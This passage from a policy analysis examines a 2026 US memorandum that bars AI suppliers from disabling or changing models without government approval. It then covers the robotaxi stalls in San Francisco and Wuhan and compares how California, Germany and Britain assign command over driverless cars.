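While both cases were pending, President Trump issued *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June. It tells national-security agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that neither a company nor an adversary has the "capability" to block, disable or degrade an AI system that American personnel depend on, or to "materially modify" it "without Federal Government knowledge and approval".

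The word "capability" makes this rule demanding, because a company can still switch off a model even if its contract forbids that and makes it pay damages. If the rule is read literally, a model hosted on the supplier's own computers fails however strict the contract is, while a fixed copy on government machines passes. The rule also covers cloud companies. In practice, agencies may accept a contract clause, since the memorandum lists clauses as one of the acceptable means.

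It is unclear whether the words about approval apply only to modifications or to the whole list. If they apply only to modifications, companies might be barred from disabling a system even with permission. The White House's public summary, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), takes the wider reading and says that nobody may disable, degrade or modify such a system "without prior approval". On that reading, an agency could let a supplier keep an emergency switch.

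The memorandum doesn't specify which official may approve, so "Federal Government" could mean a contracting officer, a general or the Secretary. As far as the law allows, agencies must end contracts with companies, including subcontractors, that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" at odds with the policy. The rules on exceptions are much more exact. The head of an agency may set up a process for waivers of up to one year and must report each waiver in writing to two of the president's advisers within 30 days.

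The memorandum does not mention trained refusals. If an agency tests a model and accepts it with its refusals, the agency has presumably approved them, and a replacement that refused more would be a material modification. But the memorandum also requires systems to be "steerable", which it defines as being able to have their internal behaviour shaped towards given objectives. An agency could cite that requirement to demand a model without the refusals.

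Under the memorandum, commanders and heads of agencies remain accountable "at every level of command" for obligations on free speech, ideological bias, unlawful surveillance and civil liberties. The paragraph that lists these obligations doesn't cover mistaken attacks or give commanders the power to approve a supplier's changes. Mistaken attacks fall under other rules, including the directive on autonomous weapons, which the memorandum orders to be updated. Systems must, however, be "controllable", meaning that people can monitor them and take corrective action. The military itself therefore needs some way to stop or correct a system, but the memorandum doesn't specify who should hold that power.

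*White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the American privacy group EPIC, accuses the memorandum of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights. The criticism has some force, because the memorandum creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court and gives suppliers no procedure for reporting suspected misuse.

### Assured service and the prevention of misuse

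The military has good reasons to refuse a remote shut-off. A unit that loses its software in combat may lose people, and an enemy who broke into the supplier's systems could send the same shut-off signal. The supplier also cannot see classified operations, so it would often have to decide without knowing the facts. If it reacted to a rumour about one operation, it might disable a system that was protecting a convoy somewhere else.

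But a supplier that cannot switch off its model or see how the customer uses it has only the contract to limit that use. If the Pentagon had used Claude in a way the contract prohibited, Anthropic might have learned of it from news reports.

A supplier's best opportunity to refuse is therefore before delivery. It can decline the sale, or it can deliver a model that refuses certain requests, if it has disclosed those refusals and the customer has tested them. However, a request to match a face against phone records looks much the same whether the person is a foreign spy or an American protester, and the model may have no way to check. When it can't, training it to refuse more of these requests will prevent more misuse but also block more lawful work.

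After delivery, someone with security clearance has to check for breaches. Claude Gov already records risk scores, so an inspector could review them and report breaches without revealing secrets to Anthropic. The inspector would need to be independent of the Pentagon, whose own inspector general declined to investigate the Starshield limits. If the inspector confirmed a breach, the supplier could stop providing new models and end the contract after a notice period. Six months would be reasonable, since the government gave itself that long to stop using Claude. The fixed copy would keep running during the notice period, so this arrangement would fit even a strict reading of the memorandum.

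The arrangement would deal less well with dangerous defects than with misuse. If a supplier discovered that its model sometimes mistook ambulances for military lorries, it could correct or withdraw a hosted model the same day. With a fixed copy, it could only send a warning and offer a replacement, which the military would have to test before installing. Commanders could stop using the faulty model at once, but only if the warning reached them and they believed it. The memorandum protects them against changes they have not approved, but it sets no deadline for acting on a supplier's warning.

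## Robotaxis stranded in San Francisco and Wuhan

A command link can fail even when nobody jams or withholds it. On 20 December 2025, driverless taxis run by Waymo, a sister company of Google, stood at dark traffic lights in San Francisco, waiting for a person to confirm that they could cross. On 31 March 2026, at least 100 cars of Apollo Go, the driverless taxi service of the Chinese internet company Baidu, stopped on roads in Wuhan. Waymo has explained its failure in some detail, but Baidu had not explained its own by early September.

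### The blackout in San Francisco

A substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of the electricity company's customers in San Francisco, Fortune reported. The outage began at about 1.09 p.m. and peaked two hours later, according to Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*. Many traffic lights went dark.

Waymo's cars treat a traffic light that has lost power as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. If the software can't tell whether it is safe to go, the car sends a request to a remote assistant and waits for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), published three days after the fire, said that the company's cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but that a spike in requests to remote assistants had created a backlog.

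Waymo (2026) gave the times in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, one of the two state agencies that license robotaxis. For the first few hours, the cars had no notable trouble at dark junctions. At about 5 p.m., the cars' requests began to rise far above their usual number, the answers slowed, and some cars did not move. Waymo suspended the service at about 5.55 p.m. and sped up its efforts to park the cars or call them back to the depot. A spokeswoman announced the suspension shortly after 7 p.m., Mission Local (2025) reported, and rides resumed the next day.

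Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars were in the blacked-out area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer, nearly two per car. Several accounts reported the number of stops as the number of cars, including KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), which mentions "more than 1,500 confused robotaxis". More than 96% of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself. People had to retrieve about 60 cars, some of which had already parked out of the way.

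The figure of 1,593 is a poor measure of the disruption. It includes stops in ordinary traffic jams, so it overstates the number of cars that were waiting for an assistant. It also counts a car that blocked a junction for an hour the same as one that paused for two minutes. Waymo's representatives declined to say how long the disabled cars had obstructed traffic, according to the record of a March 2026 hearing by San Francisco's transportation authority, SFCTA. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that in January the company had refused to give the regulator even the number of stops, citing trade secrets. Waymo released the number voluntarily three weeks later.

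### How a queue stops a fleet

Waymo has not published how many requests arrived or how many assistants were working that evening, so the following numbers are invented. Suppose 20 assistants each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they answer 40 a minute. If 100 requests arrive every minute, 60 cars are waiting after one minute and 600 after ten. A car that joins the queue then will wait 15 minutes (600 divided by 40) for an answer.

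When fewer than 40 requests arrive each minute, few cars wait long. At 45 a minute, the queue grows by five cars every minute. A threshold like this could explain why Waymo's cars kept moving all afternoon and then got stuck within an hour.

The queue also lasts longer than the surge. If requests fall to 30 a minute after the first ten minutes, the queue shrinks by only ten cars a minute and takes the assistants an hour to clear.

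In this example, doubling the staff to 40 assistants would clear 80 requests a minute, but the queue would still grow by 20 a minute. Keeping up would take 50 assistants, or software that sent 60% fewer requests to the existing staff.

The example oversimplifies by assuming an endless supply of cars. A waiting car sends no new requests, so in a real fleet the queue levels off once much of the fleet is standing still.

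The order in which assistants answer the cars also matters. Mission Local described as many as five Waymos stalled at one corner. If the first car in a line is number 400 in the queue for help, answering the four behind it early won't get them moving. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith suggests that assistants may need to free particular cars first, which is difficult when the system treats each car independently.

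At the March hearing, Waymo said it had about 70 remote assistants for some 3,000 cars across the country, or one for every 43. The Voice of San Francisco reported that they work in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. Bilal Mahmood, the city supervisor who called the hearing, asked how Waymo could justify relying on people in the Philippines during an emergency in San Francisco. Chinmay Jain, a Waymo product director, replied that the location had made no difference. He is probably right, since the length of a queue depends on how many people answer and how fast, and assistants on another continent don't lose power when San Francisco does.

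### Did the mobile networks fail?

In the first days, many people assumed that the cars had lost contact with their assistants. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the blackout had knocked out cellular networks, and that experts suspected this had interrupted the cars' communications. Smith offered three possible explanations, which he labelled as speculation. The cars might have lost all wireless service, they might have rejected the advice they received, or Waymo might have managed its queue of requests badly.

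Waymo's account supports the explanation that the cars' requests were delayed in a queue. Waymo recorded an unusually large number of requests, and a request has to get through before it can join a backlog. Nearly all the long stops also ended with the car driving on, which would be odd if no answers were reaching the fleet. The company didn't mention a network failure, although blaming the phone companies would have been convenient.

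The evidence points to congestion as the main cause, but some phone masts may also have failed and cut the link to a few cars. A car without coverage would have looked the same as one waiting its turn, and Waymo has not published records that would distinguish them.

### On hold for 53 minutes

A car waiting for permission could block people who had no connection with Waymo. SFCTA recorded at least three cars that directly hindered emergency services. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire.

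Firefighters can phone Waymo and ask a remote assistant to get a stalled car moved. That evening the city's emergency dispatchers called the line 31 times, and one spent 53 minutes on hold. Mahmood compared this with the 30 seconds that a California law would allow from July 2026. Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually phoned Waymo's chief executive and asked him to get the cars off the road, which Waymo then did. A city can't rely on its mayor being able to reach the chief executive, and the call would not have helped a firefighter who needed one particular car moved immediately.

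When nobody answers, firefighters and police officers have to move the cars themselves. Waymo knows of two such cases. Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs the city's emergency management department, said her colleagues were becoming "default roadside assistance" for the company.

At the hearing Sam Cooper, who manages Waymo's response to incidents, accepted "full responsibility for the communication gaps". His admission covered the unanswered telephone but not the decision to have cars wait at junctions for an answer.

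### Bad management or missing rules

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies the safety of driverless cars, told Fortune that the cars' own software did not appear to have failed. He called the episode an "operational management failure", because Waymo could not help so many cars at once. He thought the company should have suspended the service as soon as the cars got into difficulty.

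Waymo's timeline partly supports him. The company suspended service 55 minutes after the surge in requests, and a queue can grow very long in that time. Waymo's representatives answered that their protocol is to get passengers to their destinations, so they did not immediately cancel trips and pause the service. That is a good reason to finish trips already under way, but Waymo could have done so while refusing new ones. Even an earlier suspension would not have cleared the streets at once, because cars returning to the depot would have met the same dark traffic signals.

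Koopman's description is mostly right, but it understates the designers' responsibility. Somebody at Waymo decided that a car should keep waiting for an answer even where it blocked others. After a minute or two without an answer, the car could instead have pulled over or turned into a side street if it was safe. The queue would have been just as long, but fewer of the waiting cars would have blocked a junction.

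Missy Cummings, who heads a robotics centre at George Mason University and once advised the federal road safety regulator, said federal rules should ensure "backup remote operations" for catastrophic failures, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*. She and Koopman think companies should meet extra permit conditions once their fleets pass a certain size. Koopman would also require proof that a fleet can handle an earthquake.

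Waymo responded that it had introduced the confirmation checks early on as a precaution and was now adapting them to its larger fleet. In January it told the state regulator that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issue that the regulator's current rule-making needed to address. It also opposed a fixed response time for passengers who call customer support, arguing that a standard would impede innovation.

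Cummings's argument is stronger. Waymo decides how many assistants to employ, but having too few can also harm other people, such as a patient in a delayed ambulance. A company in that position will tend to hire only enough for a normal Saturday. A rule could require each operator to show that it can keep the roads clear when, say, a third of its cars send requests for help within the same 15 minutes. The company could choose whether to do this with more people or better software. Backup staff would be of little use after an earthquake that also brought down the mobile networks, so the cars also need to be able to get out of the way without help.

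### Waymo's changes and the fireworks

Waymo's main remedy is to reduce how often its cars ask for confirmation. Staff can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context when they reach a dead traffic light. An alert also warns the company when requests about dead traffic lights suddenly increase. Waymo told the city that it had improved its ability to add staff during major incidents, trained the people who answer the emergency line and introduced a system for dealing with the most urgent problems first.

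Reducing the requests is a sensible first step, but it removes a human check at junctions where traffic is most chaotic. Waymo has not said how often its assistants told a car to stay put. Removing the check would mostly save time if they almost never did, but it could cause collisions if they did so in one case out of twenty.

At the hearing Cooper could not say how many extra staff Waymo had hired. He also would not commit to a proposal from the fire and emergency departments to feed their "avoid the area" notices into Waymo's software, though he offered to discuss it.

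On 4 July 2026, Waymos again blocked traffic in San Francisco, this time around the Independence Day fireworks. More than 30 got stuck in the only parking area for the show, and others stopped in traffic lanes and trapped public shuttle buses, according to KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* (2026). Sam Gebler, president of the firefighters' union, said that when the first car in a line doesn't know what to do, "the rest turn into paperweights". Crowds and heavy traffic caused the July blockage, and there is no public evidence about whether remote assistance was also overloaded.

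The fix for blackouts evidently doesn't prevent problems during fireworks. Lurie, who had championed driverless cars, wrote to California's transportation secretary that companies should prove they are ready for big events before deploying at them. He can only ask, because the state, not the city, regulates robotaxis. Waymo answered that it had successfully supported other large events, including World Cup matches.

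### Stopped on the elevated roads of Wuhan

Police in Wuhan began receiving calls at 8.57 p.m. on 31 March, according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). TechNode (2026) reported that Apollo Go cars were standing in fast lanes and in the middle of elevated roads with their hazard lights flashing. In a video cited in The Express Tribune's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026), a traffic officer put the number at 100 or more. Baidu had over 1,000 cars in the city, so many of them may have kept going, and nobody has explained how the stopped cars differed from the rest.

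One passenger, Lu Guanggu, was on an elevated section of the Third Ring Road when his car stopped. Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, reports that Lu called customer service repeatedly without an answer, and that after half an hour a recorded voice in the car blamed a "network issue". He could open the doors but stayed inside because of the fast traffic. According to HK01's *蘿蔔快跑癱瘓？*, the car drove itself to the side of the road after nearly two hours, but Lu did not dare to get out until the police and an Apollo Go driver arrived. The company offered him a free ride, a second free trip and two vouchers worth 20 yuan each.

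Other passengers fared better. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) quotes one whose emergency call went through in about ten seconds. The agent told him the network had failed, promised a refund and let him leave the car. The police reported no injuries, though videos showed that other vehicles had rear-ended some of the stopped taxis.

### The missing explanation

In the early hours of 1 April the police announced a preliminary finding of "system failure" and said the investigation was continuing. That could mean a broken server, a faulty update or a lost connection. Baidu told passengers, through its staff and a recorded message, that the network was to blame, but a standard apology to customers is poor evidence of the cause.

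Several people have proposed explanations. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University in Shanghai, told Wang that because so many cars stopped at once, a breakdown in communication with Baidu's servers was more likely than a fault in the driving software. An unnamed industry insider thought an unexpected event had triggered a safety self-check. *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a commentary carried by the news site 凤凰网, states as fact, without citing evidence, that the cars lost their connection to the servers and then stopped where they were, as their safety rules required.

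NOWnews' *中國百輛「蘿蔔快跑」癱瘓釀事故初步原因曝！傳北京停發牌照*, a Taiwanese news report that credits Nikkei Asia and Reuters, gives a different account, in which officials preliminarily concluded that Baidu engineers, acting without authorisation, had ordered moving cars to stop on the spot so that they could collect data. If so, the command link worked and the cars obeyed. Authentication would not have prevented the stoppage, because the order would have come from people who held the right keys. Baidu would have needed a rule that no single team can send an order to many cars at once, or at least software that refuses to halt a car on an elevated road for a test.

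This account is second-hand and unconfirmed, but it is more specific than the others and would explain why the cars stopped together. Lu's experience is no better evidence for it than for a network fault, since the car could have driven itself to the roadside in either case.

Wuhan's transport bureau had promised to publish the results of its inquiry, and NOWnews expected a final report by the end of May. As of 23 July, neither the government nor Baidu had disclosed details of the cause, according to The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026). FintecDaily wrote in September that Baidu had still not published the cause or its repairs. Without a published finding, nobody outside the investigation can say whether the cars in Wuhan lost their link.

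### When a safe stop becomes dangerous

Stopping is usually sensible when a single car's software can't handle a situation. Its hazard lights warn other drivers, who go round it, and a recovery crew can take it away. If each of 1,000 cars has a one-in-a-thousand chance of stopping in any hour, and the stops are independent, a city will see about one stopped car an hour, and a hundred at the same moment would be almost impossible.

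Cars in one fleet run the same software, use the same servers and rely on the same remote assistants, so one cause can stop many of them at once. If removing one car took a crew half an hour, ten crews would need five hours to remove 100 cars, even without delays from the traffic jams those cars had caused. Passengers would be calling the same help line throughout.

Where the cars stop matters as much as how many stop. An automated car that can't continue should reach a stable, stopped state, which engineers call a "minimal risk condition". Smith has argued for years that this term needs a minimum standard. He thinks a car arguably shouldn't count as "level 4", the industry's label for cars that need no human to step in, if it simply pauses in a live lane where a human driver wouldn't. Similarly, Zhu said the cars in Wuhan should ideally have pulled over to the roadside.

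A designer who tests one car at a time can easily miss this. A better test is to imagine the whole fleet doing the same thing at once. Waiting at a junction works for a single car but not when 50 others are waiting nearby. Turning into the nearest side street works more often, until the side streets are full.

### The Chinese authorities respond

Apollo Go stopped taking orders throughout Wuhan on 1 April. Two weeks later three ministries met with local officials and launched a nationwide self-inspection campaign, Xinhua's *China urges orderly road testing of intelligent connected vehicles* (2026) reported. The authorities also planned to assess the technology's maturity and safety at national, local and company level, according to heise online's *Chinese authorities issue no new robotaxi licenses for now*.

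At the end of April, Bloomberg cited unnamed people familiar with the matter in reporting that China had stopped issuing new permits for driverless cars, according to The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026). Companies could not add robotaxis to their fleets, start new trials or move into new cities. Existing services could continue, and Baidu's rivals Pony AI and WeRide said theirs were running normally. Reuters could not immediately verify the halt, and the ministries did not respond to its questions, according to The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage Bloomberg News reports*. The halt is plausible, since Bloomberg also reported its end in July, but China appears never to have published a text of it that companies could read or challenge.

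China's freeze on new robotaxi licenses held back companies that had nothing to do with the failure, and only the inspections addressed the thousands of cars already on the roads. But the freeze also gave the whole industry a reason to check its systems before expanding. The United States had no equivalent power because it has no federal safety law for driverless cars, as Gioino (2026) points out in *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*. Waymo resumed rides in San Francisco the day after the blackout, while Baidu's customers in Wuhan waited four months.

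The industry-wide review ended in late June, and permits gradually resumed. From early July, Wuhan residents saw Apollo Go cars on the streets again, some with safety drivers. By 3 August passengers could order rides in three districts, according to 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). FintecDaily described a cautious return limited to the outskirts, and found that customers in one of the districts could place orders but waited a long time without getting a car.

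China is also preparing new rules. OECD's *Autonomous Vehicle Malfunction in Wuhan Prompts Chinese Road Safety Law Reform* (2026), a summary written by software, links the incident to a proposed law that would define manufacturers' responsibilities. The 凤凰网 commentary describes a compulsory national standard, whose draft was completed in June, under which a car must manage by itself when its connection is unstable or remote assistance fails, and may not simply pass the problem to a remote operator.

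That requirement would have helped in San Francisco, where cars stood in the road because they were waiting for human help and nobody was free to give it. It would also have helped in Wuhan if the cars there lost their connection, but not if Baidu's own engineers told them to stop, because in that case the cars were never out of contact.

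## Driverless-car rules in California, Germany and Britain: who may give the vehicle orders

Driverless-car laws in California, Germany and Britain differ on who can order a car to stop or move. California's latest rules, adopted in 2026, require companies to answer emergency crews within 30 seconds. Germany's 2021 law gives a human supervisor power over the car and requires the car to stop if its radio link breaks. Britain's 2024 Act leaves most of the details to later regulations.

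### Three laws at different stages

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses robotaxis alongside the state's utilities commission, announced its rules on 28 April 2026 in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The rules implement Assembly Bill 1777, which the governor signed in September 2024. The duties towards emergency crews took effect on 1 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles autonomous vehicle regulations*. The DMV's *Order to Adopt* for Article 3.8 covers cars in regular service. The *Order to Adopt* for Article 3.7 covers testing, but its definitions and rules for remote staff also apply to cars in service.

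Germany changed its Road Traffic Act in July 2021. The government's bill in the Bundestag, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes*, was meant to move driverless cars from trials into regular service, at first within fixed areas. An ordinance adds duties for the manufacturer, the technical supervisor and the keeper (the person or company that runs the car).

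Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* became law on 20 May 2024. According to SHMA's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on*, a car with no responsible user aboard needs an "authorised self-driving entity", which is responsible for how the car drives, and a licensed operator to oversee it. The government can't authorise any car under the Act until it has issued a statement of safety principles. In June 2025, it planned to have the full scheme working in the second half of 2027 and to allow pilot taxi services under separate permits from spring 2026.

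### Who must answer, and how fast

During the San Francisco blackout, a dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo. California now requires a telephone line for emergency officials whenever driverless cars are on the road, and staff must pick up within 30 seconds. A firefighter beside the car must also be able to reach staff within 30 seconds through a two-way voice device. Whoever answers must have "situational awareness" of the car, so a call centre that only takes messages wouldn't be enough.

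The 30-second limit applies only to answering the call. The rules set no time limit for moving the car or for answering a car's own requests for help, which piled up during the blackout. A company must describe how it decides how many remote assistants to have on duty, and report the average and maximum delay on the connection between them and the cars. This information could help the DMV spot a company with too few staff.

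In Germany, when a car brings itself to a safe stop, the technical supervisor must immediately contact the passengers and take whatever steps road safety requires. The law sets no limit in seconds. The Act's list of the supervisor's duties doesn't mention fire crews, but a supervisor who ignored their calls would almost certainly be failing to take the necessary steps.

In Britain, the licensed operator will have general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems during a journey, according to *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a summary by the law firm CMS. The regulations could turn that into a 30-second rule like California's, or leave the conditions to be set in each licence.

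### Who may order the car to stop or move

In California, orders from emergency crews mostly go through the company. Its remote staff must be able to immobilise the car, move it as an official directs or let the official move it. During a traffic stop or an inspection, the staff must obey the officer's commands and may not move the car unless an officer tells them to.

An emergency official, such as a dispatcher, firefighter or police officer, can also clear a whole fleet out of an area by sending the company an "emergency geofencing message", which identifies the area and how long cars must stay away. Under the Vehicle Code section reproduced by FindLaw, the company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area. The deadline applies to the company's instruction, so the cars may take longer to leave.

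Officials first have to notify the company that they want to use the system, and the company then has 30 business days to tell them how. A city that gave notice on 1 July might have waited until mid-August, after the Independence Day fireworks at which Waymos trapped shuttle buses.

A third way to give the car orders is through an override on the vehicle itself. The DMV's announcement lists access to manual override systems as a requirement, but the rules require the company to give police and firefighters access only "if the autonomous vehicle is equipped with an override system".

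The German supervisor, who must be a human being, can deactivate the self-driving function at any time, and the car then brings itself to a safe stop. If the car can't continue without breaking a traffic rule, for example because a lorry blocks its lane beside a solid line, it stops and proposes a manoeuvre for the supervisor to approve or reject. The supervisor can also specify a manoeuvre, but the car must not carry out one that would endanger people. This helps guard against careless supervisors and forged commands.

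Passengers can also deactivate the car, because a Bundestag committee added them to the bill. This provision does not give the police the same power, but German traffic law places officers' signals and directions above all other traffic rules, and a driverless car must obey traffic law. In practice, the car can obey an officer's raised hand only if its software recognises the gesture.

In Germany, the supervisor of a driverless car approves its manoeuvres but does not steer it. Germany regulates remote driving separately and measures the delay on the link as the distance, in metres, that the car travels before the remote driver's control takes effect.

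Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* deals with police powers to stop and seize automated vehicles, but most of the operator's duties towards emergency crews will have to come from regulations. Section 13, which was not in force when the Act was passed, allows these regulations to require operators to comply with conditions attached to their individual licences.

### What the car must do when the link fails

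California lets the company choose how the car responds to a lost link. The company must monitor the link continuously and have a redundant communications network. It must also describe what the car can do if the link fails or degrades, and how staff will deal with a car that stops because of this. A company could therefore propose that the car stop or keep driving when the link is lost, and the DMV would judge the proposal as part of the application. If the driving system itself fails dangerously, the car must be able to stop in a controlled way, out of the traffic lanes as far as practicable.

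In Germany, a driverless car must have a sufficiently stable radio link that is protected against unauthorised interference. If the link breaks or someone accesses the link without permission, the car must put itself in a "minimal-risk state", which the Act defines as standing still in the safest possible place with the hazard lights on. In effect, the car may drive only while it has a secure, working link, even though it doesn't need the link to steer.

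The German rule makes sense for one car, since nobody could recall a car that drove on without a link. It makes much less sense for a fleet, because one network failure could stop every car in a city at about the same time, with results like those in Wuhan. A car that can drive safely by itself would cause less trouble by finishing a short trip or returning to its depot.

The German text leaves some room for this, because the safest possible place might be a car park two streets away. The Act does not limit how far the car may drive to reach it, or specify how many seconds without a signal count as a broken link. Manufacturers and the approval authority have to settle both.

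The duty to stop after an intrusion also lets an attacker block a road just by being detected. Stopping is still better than letting the attacker steer the car, but designers should make sure that one detected intrusion doesn't halt every car in the fleet.

Britain's Act contains no equivalent rule on lost links. Its safety principles must aim for automated cars to drive at least as safely as careful and competent human drivers. A car that stopped in a motorway lane whenever its signal dropped would presumably fail that standard, but an operator can't yet look up what the car should do instead.

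### What the company must record

The German records would be the most useful for finding out what happened to a command link. Section 1g of the Road Traffic Act requires the keeper to store 13 kinds of data, including the car's position, the times at which a supervisor approved manoeuvres, the connection's delay and bandwidth, and the commands sent to the car from outside. The keeper must store them when the supervisor intervenes, when operation is disrupted, and in accidents and near misses. With such data for each stalled Waymo in San Francisco, investigators could have told which cars were waiting in the queue and which had no signal.

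California's rules focus more on collisions. A recorder must keep at least 30 seconds of sensor data from before a crash, and the company must preserve the data for three years. These duties don't apply when a car merely stands in the road. The company instead files a quarterly report on immobilisations, which covers how long the car stood still, how staff tried to move it, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle, and whether any of the company's other cars were stuck within 50 metres.

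The immobilisation report does not include the cause. Another report lists "loss of communication" as a possible cause, but that report is for cars with a human in the driver's seat. The DMV can ask a company separately what contributed to an incident, but adding a field for the cause to the quarterly form would save it from having to ask each time.

Detailed records also reduce passengers' privacy, since position data can reveal where people live, work and go at night. A log of commands and connection quality would be enough to answer most questions about a lost link, without keeping a passenger's whole journey.

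British regulations can require operators to collect and share information. The Act also provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to prevent them from happening again, without assigning blame, much as the AAIB did with the runaway Airspeeder drone.

### Who pays for a failure

California penalises the company that holds the permit. Under *Vehicle Code section 38752*, as published by Public.Law, a police officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic rule can issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance", which identifies the alleged violation, its time and place, and the number plate. After a traffic stop, the officer leaves the notice with the registration papers in the empty car. The company must forward it to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer has marked it for priority review.

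ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations; autonomous trucks get testing green light* calls these notices citations, but they carry no fine under the rules. Critics quoted by Land Line, an American magazine for lorry drivers, pointed out that the bill didn't specify what happens to a company that receives one or fails to report it. The DMV's rules partly fill this gap by letting the department restrict or suspend a permit for breaking any of the deployment rules, normally after 30 days' notice but immediately if a hazard is imminent. The department can reduce a company's number of cars, operating area or hours, or require a person on board. Losing part of its fleet would probably harm a company with thousands of cars far more than a traffic fine would.

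Germany spreads responsibility more widely. The keeper is liable for injuries and damage caused by the car's operation, even when not at fault, and must carry insurance that also covers the supervisor. A supervisor who negligently injures someone can be prosecuted under ordinary criminal law. Having an identifiable supervisor makes it easier to establish who gave an order, but it could also let an employee take the blame for a company that assigned one supervisor too many cars.

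In Britain, operators that break their licence requirements can face civil sanctions, including fines, according to CMS. The Act also makes it an offence to withhold safety information or to give false information about safety. These sanctions cannot apply to anyone until operators hold licences under the Act.

### A firefighter, a stalled car and no network

Suppose an empty driverless car has stopped across the entrance to a burning block of flats, and the fire engine can't get past. The mobile network is down in the whole district.

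In California, the firefighter tries the car's voice device and gets no answer, because its backup network uses the same dead masts. She radios her dispatcher, who has a landline and reaches the company in 20 seconds. The company has met the 30-second rule for its telephone line, but its employee can't see the car or send it an order. A geofencing message would have the same problem, since the company could direct its fleet within two minutes without the instruction reaching this car.

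The firefighter then has to rely on the company's First Responder Interaction Plan, a public document that the DMV requires. It must include instructions that let crews act "independently or in concert with" remote staff to drive the car or otherwise remove it from the road. If the car has an override or a steering wheel she can use, and she has been trained to use it, she may be able to move the car in a minute. If it has neither, her crew will have to tow it or push it aside with the fire engine.

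The company would have to report that the car had blocked an emergency vehicle. It might also have broken its promise that officials can reach its staff through the voice device within 30 seconds, because the rule makes no exception for a network failure. The DMV could then ask why the links in a "redundant" network depended on the same masts.

In Germany, the car would have stopped in front of the building because its link broke and its software rated that the safest place available. The technical supervisor can't approve a manoeuvre without a link. A police officer's directions are binding, but a car that has shut itself down might not respond to them. The firefighter could climb in and perhaps count as a passenger entitled to deactivate the car, but deactivating it would only keep it where it is.

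Her crew would probably have to drag the car away under the German police and fire services' general powers to remove dangers. The rules also require a stopped car to be removed from the road without delay. Bitkom's *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026), a position paper from the German digital industry's association, calls for a workable reading of this duty, in line with the rules for conventional vehicles. That is a fair request for a car in a lay-by, but a fire engine blocked by a stopped car shouldn't have to wait for a recovery crew from across town.

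In Britain, the operator's duties in an emergency would depend on regulations and licence conditions still to come, but a firefighter in England doesn't need the operator's permission to move the vehicle. The Fire and Rescue Services Act 2004 lets authorised firefighters move or break into a vehicle without its owner's consent if they reasonably believe it necessary to put out a fire or protect life. Parliament wrote that power with ordinary parked cars in mind, but it applies equally to driverless ones.

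A legal right to move the car is not enough when it weighs two tonnes and its parking brake is locked. The car needs a release that works without a network, frees the wheels and lets a crew roll or drive it at walking pace. California's rules on overrides and training come closest to requiring this, but they should drop the words "if equipped" so that every car must have an override.

### Should the police control the car directly?

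Neither California nor Germany lets police send commands to driverless cars from their own system without asking the company, and Britain hasn't settled its detailed rules. This power would let an officer stop a driverless taxi carrying a suspect without waiting for an employee to pick up the phone. It would also let a fire chief clear a street even if the company's control room had failed.

The emergency services have a strong case for some access, since their staff had to move cars themselves during the San Francisco blackout. The bill author's office argued that crews need better communication and safety tools to do their job in time (Office of Assemblymember Phil Ting (2024)). That supports a staffed phone line and an override at the kerb, but doesn't by itself support giving police an override they can use from across the city.

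Companies have said little publicly about direct control. ABC7 News reported that after the DMV adopted its rules, the lorry company Aurora welcomed the path for driverless freight and Waymo said it was reviewing the final text. A company might reasonably worry about liability if an officer who couldn't see the traffic stopped one of its cars in front of a bus.

Civil-liberties groups raised the main objections before robotaxis were common. In January 2014 Statewatch, a European group that monitors policing, published plans by a network of EU police forces to develop a device for stopping cars remotely. Its director, Tony Bunyan, asked for evidence that the device was needed and for guidelines on its use. In 2022 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group, raised a related concern about police using driverless cars' cameras for surveillance.

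These objections seem right about remote control. A traffic stop restricts the freedom of everyone in the car, as the US Supreme Court recognised for passengers in 2007. An officer at the roadside has to stop each car and face the people inside. A remote command removes that effort, so an officer could stop fifty cars as easily as one, or send a passenger somewhere she hadn't asked to go. If the same system reported where each car was, officers could also follow people without stopping anyone.

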